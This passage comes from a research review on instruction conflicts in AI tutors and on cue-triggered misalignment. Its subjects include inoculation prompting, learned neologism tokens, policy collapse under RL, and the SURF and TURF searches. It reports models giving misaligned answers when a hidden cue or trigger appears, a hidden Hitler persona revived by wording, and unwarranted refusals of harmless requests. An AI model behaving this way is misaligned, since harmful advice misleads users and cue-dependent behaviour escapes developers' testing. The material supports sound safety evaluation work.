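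In the policy tests, Qwen3 8B fully broke the stated policy in only 1.8% of single requests, yet here it followed the operator's instruction over a later one no more than 12% of the time. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Varshney and colleagues told the model in the system prompt that it was not allowed to do anything the policy prohibits, while Laddha and colleagues used a plain instruction under the heading of an operator policy. A model may reasonably treat a plain instruction about field names as a preference that a later message can change. Running the same conflicts with and without an explicit prohibition would test this.

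### Two roles with equal authority

Sometimes the prompt doesn't indicate which instruction should take priority. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) put two opposed personas in one system prompt with equal standing. One of their eight pairs, a supportive ally who builds on what people think and a critic who looks for the weakest point and presses on it, resembles the tutor and the reviewer. Five small to mid-sized models each answered 20 tasks per pair, with ten written to favour each persona. Another language model labelled the answers.

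When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models said no in 72% of cases. While doing the tasks, they declared the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in the remaining 42%. Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure in their agent tasks, where a keyword search detected a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of any model's replies.

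The models may sometimes have stayed silent because they were following instructions. Lee and colleagues told them to answer as a single person or combined identity, and pointing out contradictory instructions would break character. The direct question also gives the model a reason to look for a conflict.

Of the answers, 45% followed one persona, 30% blended the two, 23% presented them separately, and 2% were refusals or questions about which to follow. One judge placed 35% of the blends to one side of the middle on a five-point scale between the personas, while a second judge placed 54% there, so the exact share of uneven blends is uncertain. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the blends favoured the buyer.

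The way the prompt combined the personas changed the form of the answer far more than paraphrasing did. Naming each persona and giving it its own description led to more answers that presented the two separately, while merging the descriptions without names led to more answers that took one side. On average, 28% of answers would have to move to a different category to make the distributions for two ways of combining the personas match, compared with 3% for paraphrases of a single way.

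Part of the lean in these answers may come from the models' default persona rather than from weighing the two personas, because the models weren't always neutral even when given no persona.

### Telling the failures apart

The school can separate the three explanations by swapping who asks for what, as Laddha and colleagues did when they gave every source each instruction equally often. The table shows what each failure would look like if it occurred alone, with the school's rule in the system prompt and the pupil's request after it.

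| Failure | School wants hints, pupil states no preference | School wants hints, pupil wants code | School wants code, pupil wants hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't produce the stance | Code | Code | Code |
| Returns to its default | Hints | Code | Code |
| Lets the later instruction win | Hints | Code | Hints |

If the model gives code when nobody asks for it, the school should first try a clearer prompt and a few worked examples. If those fail, the model needs training under the tutor's prompt, with a reward for the tutor's behaviour. If the model has stopped distinguishing the two stances, recognition training is an option that takes fewer resources. The test should use written replies, because multiple-choice questions can make the loss look almost total when it isn't.

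A model that returns to its default can already tutor well, so more examples of good tutoring wouldn't fix the problem. It needs training on conversations in which pupils argue, invent emergencies or propose a role-play, and the school can add a classifier to catch finished code. OpenAI's models resisted the adversary best in the policy tests. Varshney and colleagues link this to training that ranks system instructions above the user's, though the models differ in many other ways. The school should also test long, friendly conversations. The adversarial tests lasted at most seven turns, so they can't show whether a model drifts back over an hour of ordinary tutoring.

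If the model follows the later instruction, the school has to decide whose wishes come first and state that in the prompt. Repeating the rule after the pupil's message may help, but not reliably. In Qwen 3, this raised the rate at which the model followed the operator by 20 to 48 points, but the model followed the operator more than half the time in only 3 of 10 configurations. When instructions within the school's own prompt contradict each other, removing the contradiction is easier than ranking the instructions. Model output rarely flags such contradictions during a task, so the school can ask the model before launch whether any two instructions in the prompt conflict.

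## Does good behaviour in one context vouch for the others?

A school can test an AI tutor on a few hundred prompts before launch, but pupils will send many thousands. Good test results carry over to the pupils' prompts only if nothing in them triggers different behaviour. In several experiments, models answered standard test questions well but behaved badly when the prompt contained a cue, meaning a feature it shared with their training data, such as a format, topic or turn of phrase. Developers often don't know which cues their training data contain, and common remedies can stop the bad behaviour on standard tests while the cue still triggers it.

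### Misalignment that depends on a cue

*Conditional misalignment* examines three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look well behaved, or nearly so, on the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment. The researchers then asked such questions again with a cue from the training data.

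They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. The cue was a system prompt with harmless instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under this prompt before fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and share of insecure code | No system prompt | Coding-style system prompt |
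|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

With even a small share of chat in the training data, the standard test missed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment, while a large share barely reduced the misalignment under the coding-style prompt. OpenAI had found misalignment only when at least 75% of the code was bad, but it tested with ordinary questions, so the threshold may be much lower in a coding context.

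Mixing probably has this effect because, when the data include good answers to chat requests as well as insecure code, the model fits them better by tying the bad behaviour to code-like prompts. When a prompt resembles code, the model still gives harmful answers, even on subjects that have nothing to do with code.

A topic can also be a cue. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

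Misalignment was much rarer when the good data came last. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding-style prompt (about ten answers in 2,400), mostly in response to two of the eight questions. However, training on chat may reduce misalignment in chat more than in other uses. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model had learned to cheat during RL. RLHF on chat-like prompts removed its misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of the effect remained on some agentic tests.

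The new tests also change the conclusion from one of the original control experiments, in which models trained on insecure code that users had requested, for example for a class, had seemed unaffected. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. An innocent reason in the training prompt can therefore limit how far bad behaviour spreads, but mentioning that reason in later prompts can trigger the behaviour.

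### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting deliberately supplies such a reason. It is meant for developers who have to train on flawed examples, perhaps because those examples also teach something useful.

1. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the flaw, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" for insecure code.
2. The developer puts this instruction in the system prompt of every flawed example and fine-tunes the model as usual.
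3. At deployment, the developer leaves the instruction out.

The instruction makes the flawed response likely before training begins, so training has less to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model shows the flaw in 1% of its responses normally and in 80% when instructed to, and that training continues until the rate is 95%. Training has to raise the logit of the flaw by about 7.5 without the instruction, but by only about 1.6 with it. Even if the whole 1.6 increase carried over to prompts without the instruction, the flaw would appear in only 4.6% of responses to them.

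Riché and Warncke, whose work *Conditional misalignment* cites, argue that the model also learns to make the flaw conditional on the instruction. This improves its behaviour when the instruction is absent, but the instruction's wording becomes a cue for the flaw. That is unsurprising, because the instruction would have produced the flaw before training too. It is more worrying when harmless prompts act as cues. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction, it gave misaligned answers when its system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

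These cues can be unpredictable. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1 a hidden persona by training it on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions and the tests all used the same formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. Telling the model to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some of the models but produced the persona 90% of the time in others.

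Another inoculation instruction, to answer as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked better. The persona returned only under prompts very close to that instruction. The wording clearly matters, but two examples aren't enough to show what makes an instruction good.

### On-policy data and reasoning

The arithmetic above suggests that inoculation should work best when the flawed responses are ones the model would already give under the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with false answers to trivia questions. The instruction was to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. One copy of GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers and another from Qwen3-32B's. GPT-4.1's own answers are close to on-policy data.

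When the prompt contained the exact instruction, the copy trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to the open questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the other copy. When the instruction was reworded or replaced with one that had the opposite meaning, the first copy gave no misaligned answers. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

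Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, reduced the effect further. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's false answers and measured misalignment under the exact instruction.

| Qwen's answers used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Written after reasoning, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

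The researchers suggest that the reasoning presents each false answer as following the user's wishes, which makes the model less likely to generalise it. But 12.1 of the 15.3 points disappeared in the version with the reasoning removed. Answers written after reasoning may differ in other ways, and the training format also changed slightly, so the reasoning text may explain only a small part of the improvement.

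These results help explain why inoculation has done well in RL, where models learn from their own responses and often reason before answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's RL runs. But their tests left out the instruction, so they don't show how the model would behave under a similar prompt, and *Conditional misalignment* used only SFT.

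### Inoculating with a new token

Another weakness of a plain-English instruction is that any user can type it. Two groups therefore tried adding a new token to the model's vocabulary, one that stands for no existing word.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model the meaning of a new token before it had any chat training. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special quarantine mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the new token in its system prompt, and tested it under prompts without that token, some of which named a similar mode.

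| System prompt in the test | Misaligned on risky-advice questions | Misaligned on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the risky-advice training, the rates were 0% and 2% with all four prompts. A comparison model without the documents reached 49% and 41%, so the ordinary word "quarantine" removed all the protection on risky advice and most of it elsewhere. The documents had given the token a meaning, and words with a related meaning became cues. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the risky-advice questions and about as well on the other tests.

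O'Brien and colleagues also ran on-policy RL, using GRPO and rewarding dangerous advice. Without protection, nearly all the model's answers became misaligned. The documents that covered several kinds of misbehaviour kept misalignment low in every run, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. In other runs, they also rewarded following precise formatting instructions. Adding such instructions to the test questions then made the models trained on the documents more misaligned, so RL had turned the format into a new cue for misalignment. The added instructions hardly changed the models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting. Training on the documents didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and using six times as many tokens of documents made the 120-billion-parameter model worse.

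In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) froze the model and trained only the numbers that represent a single token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then mixed flawed training examples with clean ones, and used the token as the whole system prompt for the flawed ones. At deployment, they deleted the token from the vocabulary so that no typed text could produce it.

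On dangerous sports advice, typing the English instruction made a Qwen model misaligned 32% of the time if the model had been inoculated with English and clean examples. After inoculation with the learned token, the same instruction made it misaligned only 0.1% of the time. The token had to be trained, because with an untrained copy of the token for "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in two of the three models.

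The method hides the trait without deleting it. Restoring the token brought back the bad behaviour, and an automated search with access to the weights found other prompts that partly revived it in two models. A hidden token also can't stop behaviour that appears without any cue. In a test of sycophancy, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time after this method, 17.7% after English inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation.

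Hiding a behaviour can help a developer who wants several stances in one model. Africa and Holmes suggest keeping knowledge of cyber attacks behind a token that the developer adds only for trusted users. Another method, gradient routing, sends the updates from harmful examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. It usually let less of the unwanted behaviour through than the token method did, but it could also remove useful behaviour. On the sports task, the training answers also included historical background, which the developers wanted to keep. A Gemma model still gave this background 89% of the time after inoculation with the token, but only 13% of the time after gradient routing.

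### When RL selects one of several policies

RL can also damage behaviour in one context while improving it in another, even when the task is the same. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* explains this with a model that behaves like a weighted mixture:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i · π_i(y|x)

Each π_i is a fixed policy that behaves differently on different kinds of prompt, and w_i is the probability that the model follows it. The model described earlier, which reasoned in English or Chinese, was one such mixture.

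Suppose RL can change only the weights, which depend on adjustable numbers η_i through w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j). If policy i earns an average reward r_i on the training prompts, the whole model earns J = Σ_i w_i · r_i. Differentiating gives

∂J/∂η_i = w_i · (r_i − J)

RL therefore raises η_i for policies that earn more than the current average and lowers it for those that earn less. As the better policies gain weight, J rises, and more of the others fall below it. The paper proves that, in the long run, only the policies with the highest reward keep any weight. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight increases its lead. Behaviour on untrained prompts doesn't enter r_i, so it can't affect the outcome.

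The researchers built a small example from Gemma 3 1B and multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. They used SFT to teach the model two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions labelled A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
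| Accuracy on questions labelled B | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of responses as Alice | about half | nearly all |

On questions labelled A, Alice earns a reward of about 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. With equal weights on the two, the expected reward J is 0.3, so its slope is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +0.15 for Alice and 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15 for Bob. RL on label A made the model answer as Alice, who refuses every question labelled B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the collapse on label B wasn't caused by harder questions or missing knowledge. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob, and its performance collapsed on label A.

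The formula predicted that accuracy on label A would double, but it rose by only about half. The researchers attribute this to their test, which always took the model's most likely output and so exaggerated small differences between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

Another version used years as labels. Each policy answered questions up to a certain year, at most 2026, and refused later ones. RL on questions labelled 2025 improved answers for 2025, and RL on questions labelled 2026 improved answers for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. If a developer kept retraining this model on recent prompts, each round would fix the previous year's failure, but the model would still fail on the next year's questions.

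The researchers built these mixtures in through SFT data that taught the refusals and tied them to the labels. In the main example, each response also opened with the character's name, which gave RL an easy way to switch characters. The experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Most of the RL experiments described earlier produced useful transfer, which suggests that complete collapses like this one are unusual.

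### Cues that nobody planted

Ordinary training data also contain cues. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces errors like this to how developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks. Each chunk teaches one behaviour, but its prompts often share incidental features, and the model may learn to treat those features as the cue for the behaviour.

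Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, to find behaviours that appear in the wrong place.

1. A researcher describes the behaviour and when it would be inappropriate, such as refusing a harmless request.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes from a long list, such as formal vocabulary or a restriction on the answer's length.
3. The model under test responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
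4. The tool keeps the prompts with the highest scores. It weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, then draws the next round's attributes according to those weights.

If one attribute appears in two kept prompts, scoring 90 and 70, and another appears in one kept prompt scoring 40, the tool draws the first attribute four times as often. The search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel for each behaviour.

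The researchers kept 75 prompts for each model and behaviour. In the search for unwarranted refusals, all 75 were failures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% were for Claude Opus 4.5. The tool selected prompts because they caused failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often users would see a refusal. A low figure may also mean that the search worked badly. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the models still typically failed in tens of percent of cases, so the failures were not flukes.

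A companion tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. One language model lists ten features of the bad response without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks those most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data and counts how often each feature appears in the corresponding prompts. The suspected cue is the most common prompt feature that also appears in the failing prompt. The researchers used TURF on Tülu 3, whose training data are public.

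- **Formal words and code.** Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.
- **Inventions.** When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he didn't. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane.

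The counts alone don't prove a cause, partly because TURF doesn't correct for features that are common throughout the data. Murray and colleagues therefore trained new models with different numbers of examples about inventions. Removing rejections of false claims or adding correctly answered questions about real inventions made the models less likely to reject true claims, and they still rejected more than 90% of false ones in every case. The 250 examples came from a larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out that whole dataset also made the models less likely to reject true claims, so part of the habit came from examples that weren't about inventions.

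Later training didn't reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, unpredictably, but in general none disappeared. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failures. A bare prompt can therefore make a model look worse than the finished product, although in the insecure-code experiment it made the model look better.

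### Testing with matched prompts

The most direct test for a cue is to ask the same question with and without it. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to resemble data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data. On the restyled questions, Tülu 3's responses were 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a Qwen model with different training data hardly changed.

A company that uses one model as both a code reviewer and a programming tutor could start by listing the features that its training data tie to particular behaviours. These include system prompts, templates, topics, repeated phrases and any inoculation instruction. The table gives some pairs for the tutor.

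| Suspected cue | Without the cue | With the cue | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the reviewer's training prompts | A pupil asks why a loop fails | The same question, laid out as a code review | Blunt replies and finished code |
| Formal wording | "Explain what recursion is." | "Elucidate what recursion is." | Code that nobody asked for |
| Answer format | A question about a quarrel with a friend | The same question, to be answered as a Python string | Harmful advice |
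| Inoculation instruction | The tutor's system prompt | The same prompt with a reworded or negated instruction added | The behaviour that the instruction requested |

There are too many possible rewordings to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also put the model in an internal state closer to the one it has under the inoculation instruction. A company could rank candidate prompts by this similarity and test the closest ones first. It should also run a search like SURF for cues that nobody suspects.

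The company should run every pair under each stance it supports, including the default persona, and compare the results with those from before the training stage. If B₁ is the rate of the behaviour after training and B₀ the rate before it, the effect of training on cue k under stance s is

C(s, k) = [ B₁(s, with k) − B₁(s, without k) ] − [ B₀(s, with k) − B₀(s, without k) ]

For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, C is about 22 points, because the coding-style prompt had no effect before training. In the invented inoculation example, the gap between prompts with and without the instruction was 80 − 1 = 79 points before training and 95 − 4.6 = 90.4 points after, so training added only 11.4 points. The company should still look at the raw rates, since users will experience the full 90.4-point gap. A second control, such as an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would show whether any added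 text has the same effect.

Detecting rare failures takes large samples. At a failure rate of 0.41%, as in GPT-4o after the extra chat training, a sample of 100 answers would contain no failures about two-thirds of the time. The company would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing three stances, each with four different cues and with no cue, would then take about 11,000 answers per behaviour. It makes sense to reserve samples of that size for serious harm and use smaller ones for faults like unwanted code. The company should also keep results separate for each question, because an average over eight questions can hide a failure concentrated in two.

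The company should repeat the tests after SFT, after preference training and after RL, since each stage can strengthen an old cue or add a new one. If a cue has an effect, the lightning-rod experiment suggests repairing this by removing some of the examples that link it to the unwanted behaviour or adding examples that pair it with the right behaviour. The next round of tests should use wordings that didn't appear in the repair data, because the model may have learned the right behaviour only for those wordings.
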